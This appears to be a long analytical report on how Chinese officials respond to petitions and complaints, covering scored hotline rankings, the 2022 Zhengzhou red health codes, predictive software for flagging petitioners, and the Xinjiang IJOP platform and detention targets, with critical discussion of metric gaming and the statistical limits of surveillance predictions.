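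| What officials did | Complaints | Share | Public satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied and fixed the problem | 269 | 31.2% | 92.1% |
| Replied and took some action, without necessarily fixing it | 325 | 37.8% | 62.3% |
| Only replied | 267 | 31.0% | 31.3% |

The satisfaction figures cover the 409 complaints that anybody rated, and any citizen could rate them.

Even the 31 per cent figure overstates how often the district fixed complaints, because about 100 of the 269 successes were answers to questions, such as how to get health insurance for a newborn. Without these enquiries, the district fixed 169 of 745 complaints, or 23 per cent. It fixed 17 per cent of complaints about people's rights and interests.

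The published cases were also the easier ones. The district had to publish at least 30 per cent of each year's petitions, and an official said that before putting a case online, his office considered whether it might cause anger or encourage others. Staff uploaded scans of the original letters, so they could not alter the text, but they could choose which letters to scan. Disputes over relocation and unfinished housing rarely appeared. In 2024 publication stopped being a condition of the office's review, and the number of posts fell sharply.

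Some of the replies were unrelated to the complaint. When residents asked the government to dismantle chemical plants whose toxic fumes were harming their health, officials replied that a rural housing project was on hold and suggested that villagers renovate. Officials sent the same sentence to parents who were worried about apps collecting personal data and to residents who wanted a bus stop, promising to take their petition "as a reference for our work".

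Hu and colleagues call this mechanical responsiveness, meaning that officials do what the assessment requires to satisfy their superiors, whether or not it helps the petitioner. A reply sent only to meet the seven-day limit is specification gaming. But a prompt refusal can also be the right answer, since some demands have no basis in law. The petition office can't order other departments to act, and a dispute over installing a lift in an old apartment block takes longer than a week to settle. So the table doesn't show how many of the 267 bare replies were evasions. Hu and colleagues do report, without giving figures, that more people in F District took their complaints to higher levels after delivery-style petitions began, even as the response rate rose.

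The system can also work. In June 2023 more than 30 migrant workers petitioned a local judicial office over unpaid wages, and officials found that the construction site's owner owed more than 130 people. The police told him he was breaking the law, and in early July, after mediation by video, he agreed to pay within ten days. One worker, who wanted the money within five, insulted a petition officer called Fang and reported her to the district's disciplinary commission. Her superiors called her in for a talk and used her case as a warning to colleagues. She told the researchers she had learned to be "cold and neutral" with petitioners. An official runs less risk by sending an empty reply on time than by getting involved and annoying someone.

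### Beijing's hotline rankings

Beijing shows more evidence of real improvement. In the summer of 2017 a resident repeatedly called 12345, the municipal hotline, about a blocked storm drain, and for two weeks nobody came. Local officials cleared the drain only after her complaint spread on social media. In 2019 the city began ranking its neighbourhood and township governments every month on how they handled such calls. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) reports that the average time to resolve a complaint fell from more than 20 days to fewer than five by the end of 2022. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of multi-department complaints that officials resolved jointly rose from 42 to 78 per cent.

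*Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness* (Zhang, Zhai and Li, 2023) describes how the city scores its local governments on their handling of hotline complaints. Each month, hotline staff phone a random sample of people who have complained and ask them to answer yes or no to whether the government responded, whether it resolved the issue, and whether they are satisfied. A local government's score is the average of the three percentages of yes answers, so it comes from complainants rather than from the officials being assessed. The city publishes the scores and ranks of all 333 governments.

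Much of the response was honest work. One district's officials inspected air-conditioner drains in June 2019 so that fewer people would call about them in July. When several departments share a case, a missed deadline counts against them all. Li, Zeng and Liu watched a neighbourhood director use this rule at a meeting in 2021. He showed the district's leaders the live figures on a screen and told a bureau chief that the bureau's missing inspection report was lowering his score.

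These three researchers work at a Beijing university, had insider access to the reform and use the city's own figures, so their claim calls for some caution. But it is plausible, because neighbourhood officials used to face almost no consequences for ignoring a blocked drain. The researchers also concede that a seven-day limit encourages quick fixes that close a file without addressing the cause. In autumn 2022, Covid lockdowns filled the hotline with complaints about confinement and access to doctors, which neighbourhood staff couldn't resolve.

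Zhang and colleagues found that governments eased off after ranking high and worked harder after ranking low. Using data from February 2019 to December 2020, they estimate that the top-ranked government's score tended to fall by about 5 points the next month, while the bottom-ranked one's rose by about 10. The change switched from a fall to a rise at around rank 150. Officials told the researchers that after a good month they moved on to other tasks, such as attracting investment. Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody changed their behavior, since a government that comes first partly by luck will usually do worse next time. After the researchers adjusted for this, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

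Another problem is that when almost everybody scores above 95, a ranking depends on a handful of callers. Beijing's hotline handled 24.195 million cases in 2024, with a resolution rate of 96.7 per cent and a satisfaction rate of about 97 per cent, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). In F District, average satisfaction across the 409 rated complaints works out at 58 per cent. The two places differ in many ways, including who does the rating, so the gap is weak evidence of which is better run.

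Liu (2024), in *莫让“满意率”成基层考核紧箍咒*, a commentary in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, describes this happening in parts of western China. Nearly 80 per cent of townships there get full marks each month, so one dissatisfied caller can send a township to the bottom even if more than 90 per cent of its callers are satisfied. Superiors name the bottom three in a circular and make them give a statement. Some callers want things no township can provide. One asked for a rerun of the national university entrance exam because a child had done badly, and another wanted a power company's pole moved because it spoiled the house's feng shui. Some townships must still win these callers' "full understanding".

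### Responsibility without power

Huan He's study helps explain why officials send empty replies. It draws on interviews with more than 60 officials in one district of a large eastern city in 2022 and 2023. Under the district's rules, neighbourhood offices must be the first to handle more than 85 per cent of the types of complaint that concern petitions and stability. But district departments keep most of the power to inspect employers or close illegal businesses. In one labour dispute, neighbourhood staff spent most of a day trying to persuade an employer to pay, and he ignored them. He agreed at once when labour department staff told him to.

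Neighbourhood offices can summon a department by "blowing the whistle", a procedure that began in Beijing. Departments come, but one official complained that they had sent somebody at random to take a photograph as proof of attendance. In that district, superiors score departments mainly on whether they take part and how promptly, and a photograph is enough for that. Another office asked for help with enforcement and instead received a letter ordering it to fix the problem by a deadline.

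He warns that officials at the bottom may exaggerate their burdens to win sympathy, and that interviews can't show how much worse problem-solving has become. His account also seems to conflict with the account of shared scores in Beijing, but both could be right, because a department that loses points when a problem goes unsolved has more reason to help than one that earns points just for turning up.

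The model of the county official who chooses between settling a dispute and hiding it assumes that the official can settle it with enough effort. A neighbourhood office without the power to make an employer pay may be unable to settle a dispute with any amount of effort it can manage, but it can send a polite reply with almost none.

Cancelling the registration of an online complaint has become harder, and officials have less need to do it. They can leave the complaint on file and add a reply that counts as completion. They can also try to influence the complainant, whose rating is now part of their score. Officials told He that when they couldn't solve a problem, they tried to placate people with extra care and kindness. Liu describes townships stalling complainants and pleading for good ratings. Liu also warns that this pressure for ratings may lead to faked data, but gives no example.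 None of these accounts documents threats over a bad rating, so there is much better evidence that officials coax complainants than that they coerce them.

A complete record can also fail to reach the people at the top, because an official can distort the summary he sends them without deleting the original. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen, who found that Chinese officials distort what they report to their superiors about online grievances.

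Beijing has recognised part of the problem. In June 2025 the State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于进一步规范和提升12345热线服务的意见* told local governments not to set unrealistic hotline targets, pursue rankings for their own sake, or hand departments' cases to neighbourhood offices. But a July 2026 article on the People's Daily website reported that most published hotline indicators still reward handling each complaint after it arrives. Some places score officials on whether they closed a case properly but not on whether the same problem became less common.

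### Red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 several small rural banks, most of them in Henan province, stopped letting customers withdraw money. Hundreds of depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand answers from regulators. In June many of them found that the health codes on their phones had turned red.

China's health-code apps gave each user a colour that determined whether they could enter public places and use services. Red was meant only for people with Covid and their close contacts. According to Sixth Tone, red codes stopped some depositors from reaching Zhengzhou and kept others already there from protesting outside the banking regulator's office.

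The city's discipline inspectors found that two city officials made the decision, Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reported. Feng Xianbin was a deputy head of the Party committee that oversees police and courts in Zhengzhou, and Zhang Linlin ran the city's Communist Youth League. They also led the "social control" department of its Covid headquarters. Three others carried out the order: an official from the stability maintenance body, one from the office that managed health codes, and the deputy general manager of a local data company. Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* gives these details.

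The method relied on venue codes, the QR codes people scanned when they entered a building. When a customer of the banks scanned a Zhengzhou venue code, their health code turned red. This happened to 1,317 people, only 446 of whom were in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code that somebody had sent them.

A county that deleted a petition misled its superiors, but the petitioner could still return to the petition office. The false health code entries in Zhengzhou restrained people directly, because every guard and ticket inspector who checked the codes would act on them. Guards could help suppress a protest just by following the ordinary Covid rules, without knowing about the banks or agreeing to help.

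Using the health codes was also cheaper than hiring security firms. At the firms' old price of 200 to 400 yuan per person, intercepting 1,317 people would have cost roughly 260,000 to 530,000 yuan, before any charge for transport. The firms would also have had to find them. With the health codes, two officials and three helpers could restrict people in other cities through a system that the government had already built and everyone had to use.

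Zhengzhou fits poorly with the hypothesis that officials hide trouble when they want a low number and invent threats when they want a high one. Officials there wanted fewer protesters, and they achieved this by creating 1,317 false positives, healthy people whom they marked in a database as a danger to public health. The published findings mention no target or score, so they don't establish that a metric caused this. But the case shows that officials who want fewer protests may invent a danger if that lets them detain or exclude the protesters.

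### How the false codes came to light

City officials had ordered the red codes, but the first official explanations were wrong or incomplete. Local staff blamed database errors. According to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022), one city district's epidemic office told a newspaper that the codes affected only people who had failed to report their arrival three days in advance. Zhengzhou's 12345 hotline told Global Times that the city had not issued the codes and could not deal with them. The hotline logged the calls and passed them to higher authorities, though it isn't clear that anyone acted on them.

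Depositors also complained online and to journalists. By 15 June the international press was covering the story, and *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported the depositors' allegations. Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors announced an inquiry on 17 June. *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* (Cao, 2022) linked the inquiry to the complaints. On 22 June the inspectors announced that they had punished all five people involved.

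Digital records probably helped once the inquiry began. Within five days, investigators could say exactly how many people had received red codes and how many were in the city, which nobody could do for the black jails. But no published account credits an automatic check or a routine audit with finding the abuse, and the data company's manager and the health-code official had both taken part in it.

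The discovery depended on unusual circumstances. The victims could see the false entry on their phones, and they knew they were not infected. More than a thousand of them had the same grievance, so they could compare cases and notice that they were all depositors. Newspapers were free enough to report it, at least for a few days. A single petitioner with a red code might well have believed the story about a database error, and someone whom a police system secretly marks as risky may never learn that there is an entry to dispute.

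In July, after the publicity and the five punishments, depositors again found their codes turning red. Sixth Tone reported this, as did Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. Yicai Global could not establish why the codes had changed.

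## Software that predicts petitioners and protests

Officials in Zhengzhou turned the depositors' health codes red in response to protests that had already begun. That year, police in Tianjin, a port city next to Beijing, bought software meant to identify petitioners likely to travel to the capital, so that officers could stop them before they left. The seller was Hikvision, a partly state-owned company and China's biggest maker of surveillance cameras.

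If such software worked well, local governments would have less need to post retrievers in Beijing or bribe clerks in its petition offices. But even the police who own the software have trouble finding out whether it works, because once an officer acts on a prediction, there is usually no way to tell whether it would have come true.

### The Tianjin system

The main account of the system is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘An Invisible Cage’*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from June 2022. IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance, had given the reporters the procurement documents. The software collects data on petitioners and scores how likely each one is to travel to Beijing. The score depends on the person's social and family relationships, past trips and personal situation. Police in Beijing and the surrounding province of Hebei jointly run the system, which has a feature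 for petitioners who regularly change vehicles to avoid detection.

Officers also build a profile of each petitioner that covers temperament, with descriptions such as "paranoid", "meticulous" and "short tempered". These are police opinions, and the petitioners may well have been complaining about the police, which could bias the descriptions. It is also unclear whether a given trait should raise or lower the score. A meticulous petitioner might plan a trip that nobody notices, or might stay at home and complain in writing.

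One rule raises the risk level of anyone who has "low social status or went through a major tragedy". This is a reasonable way to predict petitions, since many people petition because the government mishandled a tragic accident. But it gives high scores to people who are likely to have serious grievances, and nothing in the account of the system suggests that a high score leads anyone to look into the grievance. Software like this makes it easier for officials to stop petitioners without making it easier to settle their disputes.

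Somebody apparently wrote that rule by hand. The police planned to use the data later to train machine-learning models to identify which details are associated with a trip to Beijing.

Tianjin's police had tried to track petitioners by computer before. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) describes the Police Cloud, a national project to pool data on citizens. Tianjin's police issued a tender worth about 27 million yuan for their version, which could map the homes and movements of extremely persistent petitioners. The Ministry of Public Security counts petitioners among its seven categories of "focus personnel", along with terrorism suspects, major criminals and people with mental health problems who "tend to cause disturbances". Nobody has to tell people they are on the list, and they have no legal way to contest it.

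The Police Cloud in Weihai, a city in Shandong, was to import petitioners' names and their reasons for petitioning from the State Bureau for Letters and Visits. If a bribed clerk at the bureau had deleted a petitioner's registration, that petitioner would presumably be missing from the police data too, unless the police had their own record.

Officers have reasons to act on an alert even when they doubt it. Chinese police forces evaluate them on how responsive they are to automated alarms and how well they prevent protests, according to experts and public police reports cited in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser article. This applies to police in general, not Tianjin in particular. Visiting a harmless person takes an officer an hour, but if he ignores the alert and the person turns up in Beijing, his superiors can see that the software had warned him.

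### From patents to working systems

Reports on Chinese police technology often fail to distinguish between what inventors have proposed, what police forces have bought and what officers use every day. The boldest ideas tend to be in the patents. In February 2026 the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, described several. The Fujian Police Academy proposed a system that uses cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect "potential mass incidents" as crowds begin to form. Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents" from reports of people's personality traits and long-term emotional states.

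A law university in Chongqing designed a system specifically to monitor petitioners. Cameras and noise sensors would watch for strong emotion in the places where citizens meet officials. The software would also treat people as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had lacked steady work for over a year, were homeless, or had not left the house for seven days. These thresholds look arbitrary. Someone with flu could meet the last one, and it is hard to see why a week indoors would suggest that a person plans to travel to Beijing.

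A patent reflects what an inventor thinks the police might want, but it doesn't show that anyone has built the system. The China Media Project calls full deployment an open question.

Geedge Networks was at a similarly early stage. The company sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the Chinese government's system for censoring and monitoring the internet. A large collection of its internal documents leaked in 2025. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, found minutes and progress reports in which the company's researchers explored using large language models to combine location histories, social ties and browsing records. The researchers wanted to profile the behaviour of people the company deemed "harmful" and anticipate what those people might do next, and with whom.

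In 2024, the last year the leak covers, the researchers were discussing "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that AI models run on. They then turned towards knowledge graphs, an older method that stores facts as links between people, places and things. Benson and Goldstein, who recommend stricter American export controls, infer that the existing controls slowed the work. The inference is reasonable, though their evidence is mainly the timing and the researchers' remarks about chips.

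News reports differed on how close the company was to success. Barnes's *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (2026), published in the New York Times on 1 June, presented the research as an account of a company that had struggled. NDTV's *Geedge Networks develops AI tech to predict potential government dissenters in China* described the company as "on the verge" of turning science fiction into reality. Benson and Goldstein's paper supports Barnes's account. They describe no finished predictive product and warn that such systems may predict less accurately than their designers hope.

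The evidence that police are buying AI is much firmer. In 2024 the minister of public security told police forces to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing. Olcott (2026), in *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, reviewed 12 tenders for the Financial Times, with budgets from just under 1 million yuan to about 10 million per district. One town in Sichuan set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour. The new products send alerts about events such as erratic driving, crowds building up, or somebody lingering by a bridge who may be suicidal. Most of these events are already under way, and detecting a crowd is much easier than predicting who will join one.

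*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quotes a 2023 procurement document from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai. The document required software that would monitor crowds in real time and trigger alarms, but it did not specify which crowds should trigger them. Hikvision's technical documents are more explicit. Their list of alarms includes unlawful assembly and threats to petition, alongside gambling and fire hazards, according to a Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*.

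Tenders are public, but police can remove them. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reported in 2023 that police in Shanghai's Songjiang district took down the notice for a project with 26 categories of "target populations" after IPVM publicised it.

A contract proves that police wanted a capability and agreed to pay for it, but the system they receive may be less capable than promised. In *China's security state sells an AI dream*, Wang describes attending a conference in Beijing where companies pitched to police officers from all over the country, and finding it hard to tell how many of the systems actually worked. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials have a motive to exaggerate as well as vendors, because both want to look advanced and in line with national policy. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted the Chinese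 language model DeepSeek, often listing risk prediction among its uses, but these announcements don't show that officers use it.

Police use software to find and follow people. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) reproduces screens from a system in Hunan that tracks people through hotel check-ins, trains and flights, and warns of "high risk" arrivals. Its writers used to report from China and were surprised by how quickly police located them in places such as Xinjiang. In Hangzhou in 2020, a computer matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes, according to a police newspaper that Ryan and colleagues cite.

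Such systems also have many failures. ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed some 76,000 procurement notices issued up to May 2020 and judged the coordination of the country's surveillance equipment "partial at best" and its effectiveness uncertain. But when the police arrest someone identified as a fugitive, they can at least check whether the identification was correct.

Evidence that software can predict petitions or protests is much weaker. The police and state media publish successes. In 2020 software in southern China flagged a woman's marriage as suspicious when she applied to move to Hong Kong, and police investigated and concluded it was fake. That year an alert about a man who kept entering a residential compound with different companions also led police to a pyramid scheme. Both alerts may well have been right, but nobody published how many alerts turned up no wrongdoing, and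 neither case involved a protest.

National crime figures can't settle the question either. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main reason China is getting safer and cites a 12.8 per cent fall in criminal cases in 2025. Supporting that claim would require knowing how much crime fell in places that had not bought the software.

### How a wrong prediction can look right

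Suppose the Tianjin software gives a woman a high score, police officers visit her, and she does not go to Beijing. The visit may have stopped her, or she may never have meant to go. The police record is the same either way, because it doesn't show what she would have done without the visit, which statisticians call the counterfactual.

If the software gives a petitioner a low score and she travels anyway, the police discover the mistake when she reaches a petition office, but they rarely discover the software's false positives. The Fujian patent, as the China Media Project describes it, has the same imbalance. When that system overlooks an incident, it reviews the recordings to improve its detection, but the description mentions no similar step for crowds it flagged that would have gone home by themselves. Software that learns only from its misses will tend to flag more and more people.

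Training a model on police data doesn't solve this, and can produce two opposite errors. If engineers treat everyone whom police stopped as a person who would have travelled, the model will predict whom police tend to stop. Human Rights Watch makes the same point about American predictive policing, where systems trained on past police reports may just predict the usual targets of enforcement. If engineers instead count only the people who reached Beijing, the people whom police visited will look unlikely to travel, because the visits kept them at home.

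Medical researchers have run into the second mistake. In the 1990s, a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues described the case in 2015.

An alert can also lead police to grounds for further monitoring. On 17 September 2015, a drug user named Mai went to stay at a hotel in Dongying, a city in Shandong. A text message alerted the local police, who went to check on him and discovered that his sister had once been punished for "endangering state security". They then monitored Mai more closely. A provincial legal newspaper, quoted by Human Rights Watch, used the case to illustrate how the system works, but did not mention Mai doing anything wrong at the hotel. The visit gave the police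 another reason to watch him, which would make the next alert about him look better founded.

The problem gets worse the earlier police act. A retriever who caught a petitioner in the queue outside the State Bureau knew the person had come to petition. Officers who stop someone at Tianjin station with a ticket to Beijing know a little less, and officers who knock on a door because of a score know almost nothing about what the person was going to do. Benson and Goldstein observe that predictive systems move the state's intervention earlier, before dissent is visible. Earlier intervention appeals to police, but it also removes most of their chances to learn that they were wrong.

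### An example with 100,000 petitioners

A hypothetical example shows how far the police record can differ from the truth. Suppose a police force has 100,000 petitioners on file, and 1 per cent of them, or 1,000 people, would travel to Beijing this year if nobody interfered. The software correctly flags 90 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 99,000. That produces 900 correct alerts and 9,900 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alerts are right. If police stop everyone it flags and count each person who stays at home as a prevented trip, they will record 10,800 prevented trips and a success rate of 100 per cent.

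The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, the police lower the threshold for an alert, so that the software catches 95 per cent of the travellers but wrongly flags 20 per cent of everyone else. In the other, they don't use the software and instead draw 10,800 names at random.

| | Original software | Lower threshold | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 10,800 | 20,750 | 10,800 |
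| Would have travelled | 900 | 950 | 108 |
| Would have stayed at home | 9,900 | 19,800 | 10,692 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 8.3% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Petitioners who still reach Beijing | 100 | 50 | 892 |
| Trips recorded as prevented | 10,800 | 20,750 | 10,800 |
| Recorded success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The recorded success rate is useless for judging the software, because picking names at random scores just as well. The number of petitioners who reach Beijing is more informative. It falls from 1,000 to 100 with the software but only to 892 with random picks, so a government with an honest count of arrivals could tell that the software was having an effect. But that count leaves out the 9,900 people whom police stopped by mistake. Lowering the threshold improves every figure that the police can see, but catching 50 more travellers requires another 9,900 mistaken stops, or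 198 for each traveller caught.

Counting prevented trips also replaces a metric that officers want to keep low, the number of petitioners in Beijing, with one they want to raise. They can raise it by visiting people who had no plans to travel. There is no documented case of an officer deliberately padding his figures this way, but officers would hardly need to, because following the software's alerts would also inflate the count.

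The 8 per cent figure depends heavily on how rare travellers are. If 20 per cent of the people on file would have gone to Beijing, about 69 per cent of the same software's alerts would be correct. The share of travellers might be closer to 20 per cent on a list limited to people who have already made several trips. It is also too strong to assume that police stop everyone the software flags. Suzanne Scoggins, a political scientist who studies Chinese policing, told the New York Times that police often give priority to alerts about political problems. A low hit rate also matters less if police respond with a phone call than if they detain the person, which could happen after an alert from Xinjiang's policing platform.

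The police could measure the false positives by picking 500 flagged people at random, leaving them alone, and counting how many travelled to Beijing. In the example, about 42 would go and 458 would stay at home, which is easily enough to show that most of the alerts were wrong. But somebody would be held responsible for the 42, and local officials who once paid bribes over a single registration are unlikely to let dozens of petitioners through for the sake of better statistics. Comparing districts that bought the software at different times would be less embarrassing, but it would show only whether fewer people reached Beijing.

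### Deterrence without accurate prediction

The authorities may not care much whether the predictions are right. Noam Yuchtman, an economist who has studied surveillance in China, told the New York Times that without real political accountability, a system that frequently sends officers to people's doors "can work pretty well" at discouraging unrest. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, made a similar argument to Wang, saying that people who believe the state is watching them will think twice, so the surveillance doesn't need to be very accurate.

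On this view, the 9,900 mistaken visits in the example are still useful. They may deter some of those people from petitioning in a later year, and may also deter neighbours, who will have seen the police car. An official who wants a quiet district could reasonably keep the software despite a hit rate of 8 per cent.

The argument is plausible, and it explains why police forces might keep buying systems that nobody has shown to predict anything. It is hard to test for much the same reason the predictions are. If few people petition, the visits may have frightened them, or few may have wanted to petition in the first place. If the visits work by deterrence, the police also have little reason to prefer an accurate model to a crude one, because visiting the wrong house frightens people too.

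The software also doesn't work on everyone. Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old from a village in Shandong, has spent most of his adult life seeking compensation for the torture of his parents during the Cultural Revolution. In January 2022 he travelled to Beijing with his phone off, paying in cash, buying train tickets to places he was not going to, and hiring private drivers to get around checkpoints. He said that whenever he turns off his phone now, officers come to his house to check that he has not left. He has also begun to petition about the police, whom he accuses of targeting his family, so the effort to stop his original complaint may have led to a new one.

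Visits can deter only the people the police think to visit. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that the unpredictability of a huge population will remain the weak point of AI surveillance, especially when officials' mistakes cause economic or personal distress. The rural bank depositors fit this argument. A score based on past trips to Beijing would probably have rated most of them as harmless in March 2022, because their grievance did not exist until the banks stopped paying out in April.

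## Xinjiang's policing platform and detention targets

From 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang, a region of about 25 million people in China's far north-west, detained many hundreds of thousands of people from mostly Muslim minorities in what they called training centres. These minorities, of which the Uyghurs are the largest, make up more than half of the region's population. A computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), helped officials decide whom to detain. A wrong flag could lead to months or years in a camp, whereas a wrong prediction about a petitioner in Tianjin might lead to a police visit. In some places, officials apparently also had detention targets to meet.

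### What the platform collected

The plan to pool Xinjiang's police data dates from 2009, when ethnic riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes the official reaction based on accounts from three engineers who worked for the Xinjiang government at the time. Officials concluded in secret meetings that police had missed the warning signs because they could not identify the Uyghurs they regarded as separatists or extremists. The region then began to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies, and officials demanded information on suspects' relatives going back three generations.

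Xinjiang's police began publishing procurement notices for the IJOP in August 2016, and a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC supplied it. Human Rights Watch first described the platform in February 2018. It had learned from the notices that the platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also used health, banking and family-planning records.

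Teams of officials collected the rest in people's homes. They visited some families every two months and those they considered untrustworthy as often as every day. The officials had to report anything "unusual". One resident said this included owning a lot of books, unless the owner had a ready explanation, such as being a teacher.

### The rules for flagging a person

Officers used a phone app to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), describes what they found in the version from November 2017. The researchers could read the app's code and rebuild many of its screens, but they had no password and never saw the central system. Their evidence is therefore strong on the instructions officers received through the app but weak on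 how the central computers ranked people.

Much of the system seemed to run on simple "if a, then b" rules. One rule, for example, called for an investigation if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. Others covered phones that dropped off the network, people living away from their registered address, and travellers who stayed abroad "too long". Officers had to record whether people used any of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Several categories covered relatives, including those of anyone who had opened a new phone account.

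When a condition was met, the platform sent an officer an "investigative mission". For unusual electricity use, the officer received the dates and the meter reading, went to ask about the usage, and chose a reason from a menu. The choices included new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and no explanation. The officer then reported whether the police should investigate in depth. The app recorded the officer's location when he submitted information, and it scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

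An alert could end without harm to the person flagged. A police researcher described a similar data platform in Kashgar prefecture in 2016, which would flag someone who normally bought 5 kilos of fertiliser but then bought 15. Officers would visit, and if they found nothing wrong, they would record that in the system and lower the alert level.

Administrators also rated residents as high, medium or low risk. According to Kang, they often used a 100-point score with deductions for things like growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. Where all these deductions applied, a 30-year-old Uyghur with no record of any kind would lose points for both age and ethnicity.

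### One week in June 2017

The best figures on what happened to flagged people come from the China Cables, leaked Party documents published in November 2019. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. That week the platform sent four prefectures the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant the camps, and criminally detained another 706. They put 2,096 under "preventative surveillance" and reported that they could not detain 5,508 for the time being.

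| Prefecture | People flagged | Criminally detained | Sent to "education and training" | Share detained either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | none listed | 11,165 | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 542 | 2,475 | 92% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 85 | 737 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 79 | 1,306 | 58% |
| Total in the bulletin | 24,412 | 706 | 15,683 | 67% |

The figures contain small errors, which may come from the original or the English translation. The prefectures' counts of flagged people add up to 200 more than the stated total, and the four outcomes leave 419 people unaccounted for. Multiplying the week's figures by 52 would not give a reliable annual total, because nothing shows that the week was typical.

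None of the four outcomes covers people whom officers checked and found nothing wrong with. Even if officers cleared all 419 people unaccounted for, that group would be only 1.7 per cent of those flagged. The regional officials who wrote the bulletin listed six problems with the checks, mostly reasons why officers had failed to deal with someone. People had moved away, were using another person's identity card, or had died while somebody else kept using their documents. University students and public officials were "difficult to handle". The bulletin instructs prefectures to treat people who were hard to check as "risks within risks", so a person became more suspect if officers could find no information about them.

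### Where human judgement entered

Human Rights Watch found no sign that software alone decided whom to detain. People chose the conditions under which the platform flagged someone. Officers visited those flagged, and local officials then weighed other information, such as conduct at compulsory study meetings. Police and administrators made the final decision. Prosecutors and courts appear to have had no part in that decision, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest.

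The gap between Hotan and Kizilsu in the table suggests that these local decisions mattered. Hotan detained 92 per cent of the people flagged to it and Kizilsu detained 32 per cent, in the same week, using the same platform. The platform may have flagged more serious cases in Hotan, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Officials also decided whether to release detainees, and the Karakax List, a leaked file from a county in Hotan, contains their assessments. Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, describes a 137-page document with the personal details of more than 3,000 Uyghurs. *Ideological Transformation* (Anderson, Morgret and Szadziewski, 2020) quotes reasons for suspicion and detention from the file, including that someone "applied for a passport and didn't leave the country".

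Orders from above told officials to detain suspects when in doubt, although criminal courts treat doubt about the evidence as a reason to acquit. The regional committee's *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) reports a search through 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app that the authorities associated with extremist videos. The platform flagged 40,557 of them, mostly because of their connections to other suspect groups. Local officials had three days to check them and report back, and were to put anyone they could not clear of suspicion into "concentrated training".

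In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six AI systems in different countries, including the IJOP, and warn that human oversight fails when users do not comply with it. In Xinjiang, human oversight would have offered little protection even if officers had followed their instructions exactly.

### The evidence for detention targets

The best-documented order came from Chen Quanguo, who became Xinjiang's Party secretary in August 2016 and told officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". Ramzy and Buckley (2019), in *‘Absolutely No Mercy’*, found the phrase repeatedly in 403 pages of internal documents leaked to the New York Times. The Party had previously used it for collecting taxes and measuring harvests. The order set no number or upper limit, so officials could always be accused of detaining too few people but hardly ever too many.

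The evidence for numerical targets is weaker because it comes from interviews and press reports. Ramzy and Buckley write that the authorities set numerical detention targets in parts of Xinjiang, but they don't quote a document that sets one. An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in mid-2019 that there were arrest quotas "in all the locales". The official is anonymous and may not have known about every locality.

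A police officer in Aqsaray, a township in Hotan prefecture, told Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster then funded by the US government, that superiors had ordered his department to detain 40 per cent of the local population. They gave the order at an online conference in June 2017, according to the broadcaster's *Nearly Half of Uyghurs in Xinjiang’s Hotan Targeted For Re-Education Camps*. The officer said his village had sent 82 people to the camps so far, far fewer than village officials expected, but that his area had the best rate in the township. The township's Party secretary also spoke of a county order to target 40 per cent, according to Radio Free Asia's *Nearly Half of Xinjiang Village’s Residents Sent to ‘Political Re-Education Camps’*.

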